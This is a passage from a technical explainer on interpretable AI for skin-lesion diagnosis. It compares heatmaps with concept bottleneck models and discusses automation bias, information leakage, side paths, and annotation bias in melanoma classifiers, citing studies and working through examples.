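According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, for both lay people and physicians. The detailed results are weaker. Final accuracy across all images did not differ between the two orders in either group. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when they saw the AI first, but the difference was not significant after controls. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with text.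 Both comparisons use the deference measure that can count people who ignored the AI as deferential.

Pesapane and colleagues' experiment showed little advantage in giving radiologists the AI's advice either before or after their own reading. Without heatmaps, they followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when it came first and 33.9% when it came second. The figures measure slightly different things, since only in the second case did radiologists have to give up a correct reading to follow the advice. Cabitza (2023) found, however, that order mattered in experiments with 12 radiologists and 44 electrocardiogram readers, and that explanations could have no effect or even a harmful one.

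Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, as does AuntMinnieEurope's account of the mammography experiment. Accuracy is one reason, and another is that a record of the initial diagnosis would let a hospital see which errors the AI introduced and which it merely failed to correct. But diagnosing first wouldn't stop false confirmation, because a doctor who has committed to a wrong answer can still welcome an AI that agrees with it.

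### How much harm does the heatmap add?

Among lay people in Xu and colleagues' study, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 15.3 points with a heatmap and 14.6 points without one, so about 95% of the harm would have occurred without the heatmap. For text explanations, the figure is 69%. Among the hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the best estimate is that heatmaps slightly reduced the harm. The confidence interval allows for them adding at most 2.7 points to the 11.3-point loss seen without them.

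On average, then, the wrong prediction causes nearly all the harm, so removing the heatmap from a display would leave most of the problem in place. But Kayser and colleagues found that heatmaps had larger effects in particular cases, in both directions.

Heatmaps seem less reliable at exposing errors than one would hope. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, heatmaps that marked bones did not significantly help clinicians reject a diagnosis of pneumonia. Kayser and colleagues' results may differ because their participants looked more carefully. They had to rate the usefulness of every explanation, partly to make them engage with it, and busy clinicians are not asked to do this.

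Critics' more specific claim that heatmaps reinforce confirmation bias remains largely untested. Testing it would require counting how often clinicians keep a wrong first answer when a wrong AI agrees with them, with and without a heatmap. Pesapane and colleagues instead counted correct readings that radiologists abandoned, and Xu and colleagues reported overall changes in accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues find that heatmaps and similar explanations tend to improve clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions and automation bias is less clear.

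Xu and colleagues' data on lay people could provide a first test. About half of the 623 participants answered before seeing the AI's output, and each saw two images that the AI got wrong. If 30% of their first answers to those images were also wrong, the participant and the AI would have agreed on a wrong answer in roughly 190 cases, or fewer than 50 for each display. That would be enough to detect a large effect of heatmaps, but probably not one of a few percentage points.

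## How do concept-based models reach a diagnosis?

A concept-based model identifies named clinical findings in an image, and in the strictest designs it computes the diagnosis only from those findings. Clinicians who see only a heatmap have to name the finding in the highlighted region themselves. Skin cancer suits concept-based models because dermatologists already have named signs and written rules for combining them. *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* lists the ABCD rule, the Menzies method and the seven-point checklist among the ways to diagnose melanoma through a dermatoscope. A developer can train a network to detect the signs used in one of these methods, then apply that method's rule to reach a diagnosis.

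### The seven-point checklist

In *Epiluminescence microscopy for the diagnosis of doubtful melanocytic skin lesions* (1998), Argenziano, Fabbrocini and colleagues derived the seven-point checklist from 57 melanomas and 139 atypical lesions that were not melanomas. For each sign, they calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of melanoma among lesions with the sign divided by the odds among lesions without it. According to dermoscopedia's *Seven Point Checklist*, signs with a ratio above 5 became major criteria worth two points, and the others became minor criteria worth one.

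| Sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 |
| Blue-white veil | 2 |
| Atypical pattern of blood vessels | 2 |
| Irregular streaks | 1 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 1 |
| Irregular blotches of pigment | 1 |
| Regression structures (unusually white areas or fine grey-blue dots) | 1 |

*The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* gives the usual threshold: three points or more suggest melanoma, and fewer suggest a nevus. Suppose a system reports an atypical network (2 points) and irregular dots (1 point). The score is 3, so the system suggests melanoma. A dermatologist who judges the network to be regular can remove that finding without knowing anything about the system's internal calculations. The score then falls to 1, and the suggestion changes to nevus.

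The outcome depends on the threshold as well as the signs. According to dermoscopedia, a single sign is enough to make a lesion suspicious under a revised version of the checklist. The irregular dots alone would then keep the lesion under suspicion, so a display that lists signs should also state the threshold.

A checklist also limits how accurate a system can be. Argenziano and colleagues found that the seven-point checklist had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75% across all 342 lesions in their study. Pattern analysis, in which an expert judges the lesion as a whole, had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 90%. A network that recognised all seven signs as the study's observers did would still wrongly flag a quarter of the non-melanomas. The checklist might perform worse on new lesions, because the 342 included those used to set its point values.

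### From image to concepts to diagnosis

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this two-step design its current name and a general form. If $x$ is the image, one function $g$ predicts a score for each of $k$ concepts, and a second function $f$ turns those scores into the diagnosis $\hat{y}$:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The concept scores $\hat{c}$ are the bottleneck because $f$ receives no other information about the image. For the seven-point checklist, $k$ is 7 and $f$ adds up the points. In other models, $f$ is a small network or a weighted sum, fitted to examples. A developer can convert an ordinary network into a concept-based model by resizing one layer to have one value per concept, then adding a training penalty for differences between those values and experts' labels. The model doesn't need these labels for new patients.

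A network that outputs concepts and a diagnosis side by side computes the diagnosis directly from the image, so removing a concept does not change the diagnosis. It is therefore not a concept bottleneck model, although its display could look identical.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the experts' labels from images, while $f$ separately learns to get from the experts' labels to the diagnosis. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the predictions of $g$. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise a combined penalty over all images $i$ and concepts $j$:

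$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

$L_Y$ penalises wrong diagnoses, $L_C$ penalises wrong concept predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_C$. With $\lambda$ near zero, the model is an ordinary network whose "concepts" need not match the labelled ones. As $\lambda$ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

Suppose $g$ often misses faint veils. After independent training, $f$ relies on the veil score more than it should, because it was trained on correct veil labels. In sequential training, $f$ is trained on the scores from $g$, including its mistakes, so it can give more weight to other signs. Joint training can also change what $g$ scores as a veil if that improves the diagnosis. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), joint training often gives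 the most accurate diagnoses, but its concepts can drift from their intended meanings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found signs of this problem, known as leakage, in jointly trained models that diagnosed better than their concepts alone should have allowed.

A developer also has to decide what form the concept scores take. Hard concepts are yes-or-no values, and soft concepts are probabilities or raw scores. Suppose a network gives an atypical network and irregular dots a probability of 60% each and the other five signs 10% each. With hard concepts and a cut-off of 50%, the lesion has two signs and three points, so it counts as suspicious. If the rule instead multiplies the points for each sign by its probability, the score is

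$$2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.6 + 7 \times 0.1 = 2.5$$

because the other five signs are worth seven points together. The lesion now falls below the threshold. Soft concepts preserve the network's uncertainty, but they also give leakage more room. Some models mix the two forms. The independent model in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) trains $f$ on true values and then gives it probabilities for new images.

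### Correcting a concept

A dermatologist can reject the atypical network and have the system recalculate the diagnosis, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. They simulated this on knee X-rays, where the model predicted ten findings, such as bone spurs, and then graded arthritis from 0 to 3. A program replaced predicted findings with radiologists' readings, always in the same order. Correcting two of the ten reduced the root mean square error of the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

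The benefit depended on how the model was trained. Independently trained models did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but they had the lowest error once the program had corrected all ten findings, because their second step had learned from true values. In a joint model with a very low $\lambda$, correcting the findings made the grades slightly less accurate. A dermatologist using a skin model of that kind could correct a wrongly reported veil and get a less accurate diagnosis.

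Raw scores are also harder to correct, because no particular score corresponds to "yes". For bird photographs, Koh and colleagues had to set a corrected concept to a very high or very low value taken from the training data. When they passed probabilities to $f$ instead, corrections worked better, but the joint model's error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

These experiments assumed that the person making the correction was right. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic for this reason, and say that only studies with people could show whether a radiologist and such a model do better together than either does alone. An intervention also shows only how the model responds. If removing the veil lowers the melanoma score, the dermatologist still doesn't know whether veils have anything to do with how melanomas develop.

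### Concept activation vectors on skin lesions

Most existing networks have no bottleneck to correct. For these, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept activation vectors, which a researcher fits to images with and without a concept. For the veil, the vector $v$ points from "no veil" to "veil". If $a(x)$ stands for the internal values for image $x$, and $h$ is the melanoma score calculated from them, the sensitivity to the veil is

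$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v$$

In a model with only two internal values, if the gradient of the melanoma score for an image is (0.6, −0.2) and the "veil" vector is (0.8, 0.6), the image's sensitivity to "veil" is their dot product, 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36. The sensitivity is positive, so a small step towards "veil" would raise the melanoma score. The TCAV score is the share of melanoma images with a positive sensitivity, however small, so an image with a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as this one.

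Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even sets chosen at random. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random control images. They accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5, the value expected for a meaningless vector.

Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, applied the method to a model that another laboratory had trained to recognise melanomas, nevi and seborrheic keratoses, which are benign growths. Atypical pigment networks, irregular streaks, regression structures, irregular dots and blue-white veils all pushed the model towards melanoma and away from nevus. Typical pigment networks did the reverse. This matches what dermatologists learn, but most of the same signs also pushed the model towards seborrheic keratosis, so the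 scores do little to explain how it separates seborrheic keratosis from melanoma. With the smaller of two image collections, many of the concept classifiers did little better than chance, and Lucieri and colleagues left out those with accuracy below 55%.

The method is still post hoc because the network reaches the same diagnosis whether or not anyone fits a vector to it. Koh and colleagues also point out that even a good vector doesn't show how to change one concept inside the network without disturbing others, so a dermatologist can't mark the veil as absent and get a revised diagnosis. Fitted concepts also tend to be less accurate. In the bird photographs, linear classifiers fitted to an ordinary network got 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

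In *Interpretable AI for Dermoscopy Images of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, Defresne, Coutier and colleagues show that a high TCAV score can guarantee little. In their company's skin classifier, all seven checklist signs had scores near 1 for melanoma, but simple classifiers trained to detect the signs from the network's internal values averaged only about 75% accuracy. They also trained a second network on images in which a box hid the whole lesion. It chose the correct class out of ten 35% of the time, compared with 17.8% for guessing by frequency. The photographs therefore contained cues outside the lesion, and the original classifier could have used them alongside the seven signs.

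### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

A developer can also turn an existing network into a concept model called a post-hoc concept bottleneck, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou proposed in 2022. The developer freezes the network, calculates concept scores from its internal values, and adds a new final step that makes the diagnosis from those scores alone. Because the result is a new model, its concepts don't explain how the original network reached its diagnoses.

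In a similar system, Defresne and colleagues attached seven small classifiers to their frozen network, one for each checklist sign, and used the checklist to calculate the result. When they trained the classifiers only to recognise the signs, the system separated malignant from benign lesions with 72.8% accuracy. Adding a penalty for errors in the total score raised this to 76.8%, even though average accuracy on the individual signs fell from 75.9% to 74.4%. The original network reached 85.2%.

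To recover some of the lost accuracy, they suggest adding a residual term, which lets information other than the seven signs affect the result:

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) + r(a)$$

Here $a$ stands for the network's internal values and $r$ is a function that learns whatever the concepts leave out. Koh and colleagues had already noted the drawback of such side channels, which is that the list of signs would no longer be the whole basis for the diagnosis. If the veil adds 1.5 to the melanoma score through $f$ and another 1 through $r$, a dermatologist who strikes out the veil removes only the 1.5.

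### The 2024 melanoma classifier

Chanda and colleagues compiled their own ontology, or fixed vocabulary, from several established sources instead of using the seven-point checklist. A panel of dermatologists approved the ontology, which contains ten signs of melanoma and eight of nevus. Some signs, such as parallel lines on the skin ridges of the palms and soles, apply only to certain parts of the body. For the man with the brown patch, the uneven network would fall under "thick reticular or branched lines". The veil has no entry of its own and would probably count as an "eccentrically located structureless area".

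To teach the network these signs, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of all 1,981 biopsy-verified melanomas and nevi in HAM10000. They selected the signs they saw in each image and outlined where they saw them. At least two dermatologists annotated each lesion, and a sign counted as present if any of them selected it. They knew the diagnosis and were asked to explain it, which kept misdiagnoses out of the data but may also have led them to select signs that fitted the diagnosis.

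One of the nevus entries, "melanoma simulator", means a nevus that looks like a melanoma. That is more a conclusion than a visible finding, so the term seems hard to apply without knowing the diagnosis. One annotator chose it for most of the nevi, and it became the system's most common explanation for a nevus.

The system uses a fixed rule that diagnoses melanoma when at least two melanoma signs are present. Chanda and colleagues chose this threshold because it gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. They compare the rule to the seven-point checklist, which requires three points, more than any single sign can score. The two rules can still give different results, because irregular streaks and irregular dots together score only two points on the checklist but meet the system's threshold.

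Training minimised a penalty with two parts:

$$L = L_C + 10\,L_A$$

$L_C$ penalises wrongly predicted signs. $L_A$ is one minus the Dice coefficient between the Grad-CAM map for each sign and the dermatologists' outline of it, averaged over signs and images. If a map and an outline of equal size share half their area, the penalty for that sign is 0.5. If training moves the map until the two share 80% of their area, the penalty falls to 0.2. For signs that a lesion lacks, the target is an empty map.

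This concept system therefore still depends on heatmaps to show where its signs are. The display names each outlined sign and labels it "strong evidence" if its adjusted score is above 0.7 and "some evidence" otherwise. The dermatologist can tell which finding each outline refers to, but the map of its location is still coarse. When clinicians later outlined the regions behind their own diagnoses, the system's maps had an average Dice coefficient of 0.48 with those outlines, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary network. That improvement is fairly modest, given that the system had trained on experts' outlines.

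### Where the concept labels come from

Before this work, researchers relied mainly on two small collections of dermoscopic images. PH2 contains 200 images, of which 40 show melanomas. The other collection, derm7pt, has 1,011 cases with a label for each sign of the seven-point checklist. Lucieri and colleagues used its 823 melanomas and nevi, and counted how often each sign occurred:

| Sign | PH2 | derm7pt |
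|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 116 | 216 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 59 | 390 |
| Blue-white veil | 36 | 182 |
| Streaks, regular or irregular | 30 | 333 |
| Regression structures | 25 | 233 |

A network can't learn much about regression structures from 25 examples. Chanda and colleagues add that collections of this size contain too few rare lesions, such as blue nevi, and too few lesions from the face, palms and soles, where different signs apply. SkinCon instead uses ordinary clinical photographs, which dermatologists labeled with terms such as "plaque" and "ulcer" that describe many skin diseases besides cancer.

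Vision-language models can produce concept labels without an expert looking at each image. They learn from pictures and their accompanying text to convert both into lists of numbers that are close together when a picture and a description match. A photograph's closeness to the phrase "blue-white veil" can then serve as its veil score. MONET is a model of this type trained on dermatological images and text from the medical literature. The method works for any concept that someone can put into words. But if a model associates the phrase with melanomas in general, it may give a high veil score to a melanoma without a veil.

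Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Heatmaps* that automatic labelling leaves interpretation to another opaque model. Their system finds concepts without labels by cutting the training images into patches and looking for a small number of patterns that recur in a network's internal values. People then look at examples of each pattern and name it, using names such as "pigment-pattern-like" and "dark-lesion-like". The second name fits most of the lesions a dermatologist examines, so she would find it difficult to dispute.

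*ViConEx-Med* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) addresses the shortage of labels with over 10,000 artificial images of skin lesions, in which the colours and their locations are known. The system learns from labels that indicate only whether a concept is present, and it produces a separate map for each concept. It does not give a diagnosis. Patrício and colleagues propose it for triage, where a primary care doctor would use the findings to decide whether a patient needs an urgent referral.

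### The cost in accuracy

Researchers long assumed that restricting a network to named concepts would make it less accurate. The evidence is mixed:

| Model and task | Measure | Concept model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, birds, joint training | Accuracy | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Koh and colleagues, birds, independent training | Accuracy | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Koh and colleagues, knees, joint training | Error (lower is better) | 0.418 | 0.441 |
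| Defresne and colleagues, skin lesions | Accuracy | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| Chanda and colleagues, melanoma or nevus | Balanced accuracy | 81% | 80% |

The knee model probably lost no accuracy because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade, so the concepts contain most of what the model needs. It also learned faster, and a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the images did roughly as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. Defresne and colleagues' system was at a disadvantage because it had about 1,000 images to learn the signs from, while the original network could use a collection of 104,000.

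Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation of when concepts help, based on simple linear models with a very large amount of data. The excess error of an independently trained bottleneck model, relative to that of an ordinary model, is at most

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{k}{d}\Big)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2}$$

for $k$ concepts, $d$ input values, and noise of size $\sigma_Y^2$ in the diagnoses and $\sigma_C^2$ in the concept labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$, the limit is 0.10, so the bottleneck removes at least 90% of the excess error. If the concept labels are as noisy as the diagnoses, the limit rises to about 0.5. Real networks aren't linear, but the result suggests that unreliable labels would cancel much of the benefit. This matters for skin lesions because, as Lucieri and colleagues note, doctors often disagree about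 which signs are present.

Chanda and colleagues conclude that their result refutes the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their system also did better than an ordinary network in six of the eight designs they tried. But the test set had only about 200 lesions, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 75.6% to 86.3% for their system and from 74.4% to 85.4% for the ordinary network, so a real loss of a few percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. They also acknowledge that a network limited to known signs can't find patterns that dermatologists have missed, a drawback that this comparison can't measure.

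A concept model can be more accurate than an ordinary network when the test photographs differ from the training ones. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the joint concept model 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds during training, which made the background a less reliable cue. A skin model might not benefit in the same way if surgeons' ink tends to appear next to the signs it uses as concepts.

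Hossain and colleagues report the largest recent gain. Their system's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random melanoma above a random nevus, averaged 3.7% higher than an ordinary network's. This is a relative increase, so an AUC of 0.90 would rise to 0.93. However, the average covers four datasets, one of which contains photographs of ambulances and recreational vehicles. On PH2, the system reached an AUC of 0.96 using only 2 of its 10 concepts, but the test set has about 30 images, perhaps six of them melanomas.

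The system also has a much wider bottleneck than the one Koh and colleagues described. It represents each concept with a long list of image features instead of a single score, so a dermatologist has no single value to correct. The diagnosis can also depend on many details that the concept's name doesn't cover, and some of the gain in accuracy may come from those details.

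## What can concept-based explanations guarantee that heatmaps cannot?

A strict concept bottleneck guarantees that the diagnosis is based only on the findings shown on the screen, which no heatmap can guarantee. But this guarantee covers only the step from findings to diagnosis. The network can still make mistakes or use the wrong evidence when it identifies the findings in the image.

### The guarantee

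In the bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, a fixed rule computes the diagnosis from the concept values alone, so any two images with the same values must get the same diagnosis. If the display shows every value exactly as the rule receives it, it shows everything about the image that the rule uses. Anyone who knows the rule can then recompute the diagnosis, including after a dermatologist changes a value.

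For the man with the brown patch, a system with the two-sign rule might report a thick, uneven network and an off-centre structureless area, which is how it would record the veil. Under the rule, two signs are enough for a diagnosis of melanoma. The ink on his skin could affect the diagnosis only by making the system report a sign, and the dermatologist can look for that sign herself.

A heatmap has none of these properties. Two networks can produce the same map and the same 94% for his photograph, one because of the veil and the other because of the ink, so the map leaves out something that matters to the result. The dermatologist can't recompute the 94% from the colours on the screen. With integrated gradients, software can add up the pixel values to get the difference between the score and the baseline score, but the sum doesn't separate the veil from anything else in the same pixels.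 And if she decides the highlighted patch is irrelevant, she has no rule for working out the diagnosis without it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A complete list of signs can still contain errors. If a network recognises each of seven signs correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right in only 48% of lesions. In *ReCAP*, Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) checked the few concepts with the most weight in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, using five collections of medical images. Even when the diagnosis was correct, at least one of those concepts was wrong in 46% of cases. On PH2, the small dermoscopy collection, at least one was wrong in 65% of all test images.

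The list contains everything the model used, but that may not be everything that matters for the patient. Correcting the concepts on the list cannot add one that is missing. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) shows this with pictures of two types of fictional robots. The researchers know exactly which body parts determine a robot's type. In one experiment, the model's concepts covered only six of ten foot shapes. After the researchers corrected every concept, the model correctly classified 92% of the robots with listed feet but only 77% of those with unlisted feet. With the full set of relevant concepts, the figures were 93% and 91%.

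A correction with a known effect can still make the diagnosis worse. Suppose a nevus has two melanoma signs, as some do, and the system detects only one and correctly returns "nevus". If the dermatologist adds the missing sign, the count rises to two and the diagnosis changes to melanoma, which is wrong even though her correction is accurate and the rule works as stated.

### Leakage through concept scores

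A more serious problem arises when the final step receives scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Take a nevus and a melanoma that both lack irregular streaks. The network gives "streaks" a score of 0.10 for the nevus and 0.20 for the melanoma. The final layer multiplies this score by 40 and subtracts 6:

$$40 \times 0.10 - 6 = -2 \;\longrightarrow\; 12\% \qquad\qquad 40 \times 0.20 - 6 = 2 \;\longrightarrow\; 88\%$$

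Both scores are well below 0.5, so an ordinary test of concept accuracy would count the network as right both times. Yet the diagnoses are opposite, and both are correct. The difference between 0.10 and 0.20 must come from something other than streaks, possibly the veil, the ink or the lighting, and the display doesn't show which.

If the display shows "streaks: absent" for both lesions, the guarantee fails, because identical lists come with different diagnoses. Showing the scores formally restores it, because anyone can repeat the arithmetic. But the dermatologist would then read that a slightly higher score for streaks, still counted as absent, had changed the diagnosis from nevus to melanoma, and she cannot check that difference on the skin.

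Thresholding the scores at 0.5 turns both into 0. The final layer then gives −6 for each lesion, or a melanoma probability of 0.2%. This removes the leak, but the model no longer diagnoses the melanoma correctly. The same happens if a dermatologist confirms that there are no streaks, because the software replaces 0.20 with 0.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the formal definition. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it and $Y$ the diagnosis. Leakage about the diagnosis means that

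$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If half of a set of lesions are nevi like the one above and half are melanomas like the other, the true value of "streaks" provides 0 bits of information about the diagnosis. The score provides 1 bit, which is enough to settle it. A score can also leak information about another concept, for example if the score for streaks reveals whether there is a veil.

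### How researchers found the problem

Researchers described leakage soon after Koh and colleagues introduced the design. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) applied heatmap methods to the concept predictions and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021) traced several faults to soft scores. In one example, a model has to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "4" and "5", on images that contain neither digit. Both concepts are always absent, so their true values are useless for the task, but the soft scores still help to predict the answer.

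In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed hard bottlenecks, which pass on only yes-or-no values. These make it harder, but not impossible, for a model to pass on extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about simple images. Seven yes-or-no answers allow 128 combinations, far more than a model needs to encode "melanoma" or "nevus". But if every reported value is correct, it contains exactly the information in the concept. A hard bottleneck can therefore leak only by getting signs wrong, which a dermatologist can notice.

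*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández Lobato and Ortega, 2025) calls the hard version an ad hoc remedy. It uses a more general standard from information theory, that a representation should be "minimal", containing information only about its own concept.

### Leakage measured

The robot pictures allow a direct measurement. Skirzyński and colleagues trained one model with correct labels for 12 concepts, and a second type of concept model with labels for the same concepts from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They then replaced the models' uncertain concept values with the true ones and recorded how often each model named the right type of robot:

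| Concept labels for training | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |

With automatic labels, a perfectly informed user makes the model worse with each round of corrections, until it does little better than chance. To find out why, the researchers replaced each score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, using 0.5 as the cutoff. This changed none of the answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had been relying on the exact scores, as in the example of the missing streaks. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same drop on two real datasets.

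Robots with square heads are much simpler than skin lesions, and the two models differed in design as well as labels. Still, the result is a warning for skin systems that take their concept labels from vision-language models. Developers can easily test any system with soft scores by rounding the scores to 0 or 1, running the final step again and measuring how much accuracy drops.

### Side paths around the concepts

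Some developers deliberately pass extra information alongside the named concepts through unnamed values, such as the residual term Defresne and colleagues suggest. The displayed list of concepts is then no longer complete.

Espinosa Zarlenga defends this trade. On photographs of 200 bird species, with only 22 concepts available, a model without a side path was 47.6% accurate. A model with a side path of 500 unnamed values reached 73.3% and recognised the concepts about equally well. Its training included a penalty for answers that were still wrong after every concept had been set to its true value, which taught the final step to use the concepts. For each species, the five inputs with the largest weights included, on average, 4.3 of the top five from the model without a side path. When the side-path model was trained without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0. Two models without side paths,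 trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5.

The claim that a model with a side path is less interpretable can be tested by trying to recompute its diagnosis from the 22 displayed values. Nobody can do this, so the claim has a clear meaning and is not unfalsifiable, as Espinosa Zarlenga concludes it is. A strict model with an incomplete vocabulary may often be wrong because it lacks important concepts, but its list still accounts for whatever answer it gives, contrary to Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that it can't fully explain its predictions either. The stronger defence of the side path is that few clinics would accept a loss of 26 percentage points in exchange for a complete explanation.

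Side paths also make corrections less predictable. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that correcting a concept can increase the error by any amount, even if the model almost satisfies Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage. Those conditions are that the side path holds all the relevant information the concepts lack, and that information about each concept stays in that concept's own value. The error can increase because the final step has learned to use the concepts and the side path together, including the detector's usual mistakes. Correcting a concept without changing the side path produces a combination that may not have occurred in training. The theorem applies to numerical predictions with no upper limit. A melanoma probability can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points,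 but a correction can increase its error in the same way.

In practice, a dermatologist would correct one or two signs and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues simulated this on the bird photographs with 80 sets of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, the models did better once all 50 were correct, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average error at some point rose above its level before any correction. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for each correction that increases the error. This lowered the share of such orders to 51.4% and reduced the average size of the worst increase by 93%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

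### The 2025 melanoma classifier

A product can easily lose the guarantee while its display stays much the same, as happened with the successor to the 2024 melanoma system. The 2024 version could learn only from images on which dermatologists had marked the signs. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) wanted a classifier that did better on new images, so in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* they gave the network two separate outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the signs. An image without marked signs trains only the diagnosis output, so the developers could add images without paying for more annotation.

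The new system reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary network. On images from a clinic it had not seen, the new system reached 76.9% and the ordinary network 77.1%. Neither difference is large relative to the confidence intervals.

Under the 2024 rule, the diagnosis follows from the number of melanoma signs. The 2025 design outputs the diagnosis separately from the signs, and nothing forces the two to agree. If a dermatologist rejects every sign on the screen, the diagnosis stays the same. The two outputs share most of the network, so the signs may well be related to whatever produced the diagnosis, but the display doesn't show whether they are. The dermatologist can confirm that the lesion has thick, branched lines, but, as with a heatmap, she can't conclude that the system called it a melanoma because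 of them.

The 2025 display also shows only the explanation with the highest classifier confidence. Chanda and colleagues reasonably argue that a single confident sign is more likely to be correct and that a long list can confuse people. But even with a strict bottleneck, a reader shown only one of several signs could not recompute the diagnosis.

### Signs chosen by people who knew the diagnosis

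Both systems learned their signs from the 2024 annotations. The dermatologists saw the biopsy result before selecting the signs that explained it, and no bottleneck can correct this weakness in the annotations.

Suppose 30 of 100 melanomas and 30 of 100 nevi have faint lines at the edge that a dermatologist might or might not call streaks. Annotators who know the diagnosis may mark streaks in all 30 of these melanomas and in none of the 30 nevi. The label "streaks" then separates these 60 lesions perfectly, although the lines are equally common in both groups. A network can reproduce such labels only by recognising melanoma in some other way and reporting it as "streaks". Thresholding the concept scores at 0.5 doesn't remove the information about the diagnosis, because it is in the labels themselves. Testing the network wouldn't reveal the problem either if the test labels were produced in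 the same way.

The 2024 vocabulary makes this more likely. Every nevus entry except "melanoma simulator" implies that the lesion has no distinct melanoma signs. An annotator who saw thick, branched lines in a melanoma could choose the entry for those lines, but if the same lines appeared in a nevus, the fitting entry was "melanoma simulator". Identical structures could therefore get different names depending on the biopsy.

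The procedure of Chanda and colleagues makes sense if the task is to explain a diagnosis. If annotators had only needed to record which signs they saw, they wouldn't have needed to diagnose the lesion, and the researchers could have attached the biopsy results afterwards.

In the reader study, clinicians chose signs for lesions without knowing the diagnosis. Their lists had an average Dice coefficient of 0.27 with the system's lists and 0.28 with each other's, so the system agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. This is somewhat reassuring, but the clinicians agreed so little that a system with fairly distorted labels could still match them this well. A stronger test would be to have dermatologists annotate a sample again without the biopsy results, then compare how well the original and new labels predict melanoma.

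### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

Even with accurate labels, a model can predict a concept from the wrong part of an image. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) attributes part of the problem to concepts that always occur together. If a veil and an atypical pigment network always occur together in the training images, a model can predict "veil" from the pigment network without making a mistake on those images. In experiments on artificial and real images, models learned to use the right features when the concepts occurred in varied combinations and the labels were accurate. Concepts in skin lesions don't vary this freely, because signs of melanoma tend to appear together.

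The guarantee helps least with the man's lesion if the network reports "veil" because of the ink and there really is a veil next to it. Every entry on the list is then correct and the diagnosis follows from the rule, so the dermatologist has no reason to object. The system would wrongly report a veil in a later patient who had ink but no veil, and only then could she catch the mistake.

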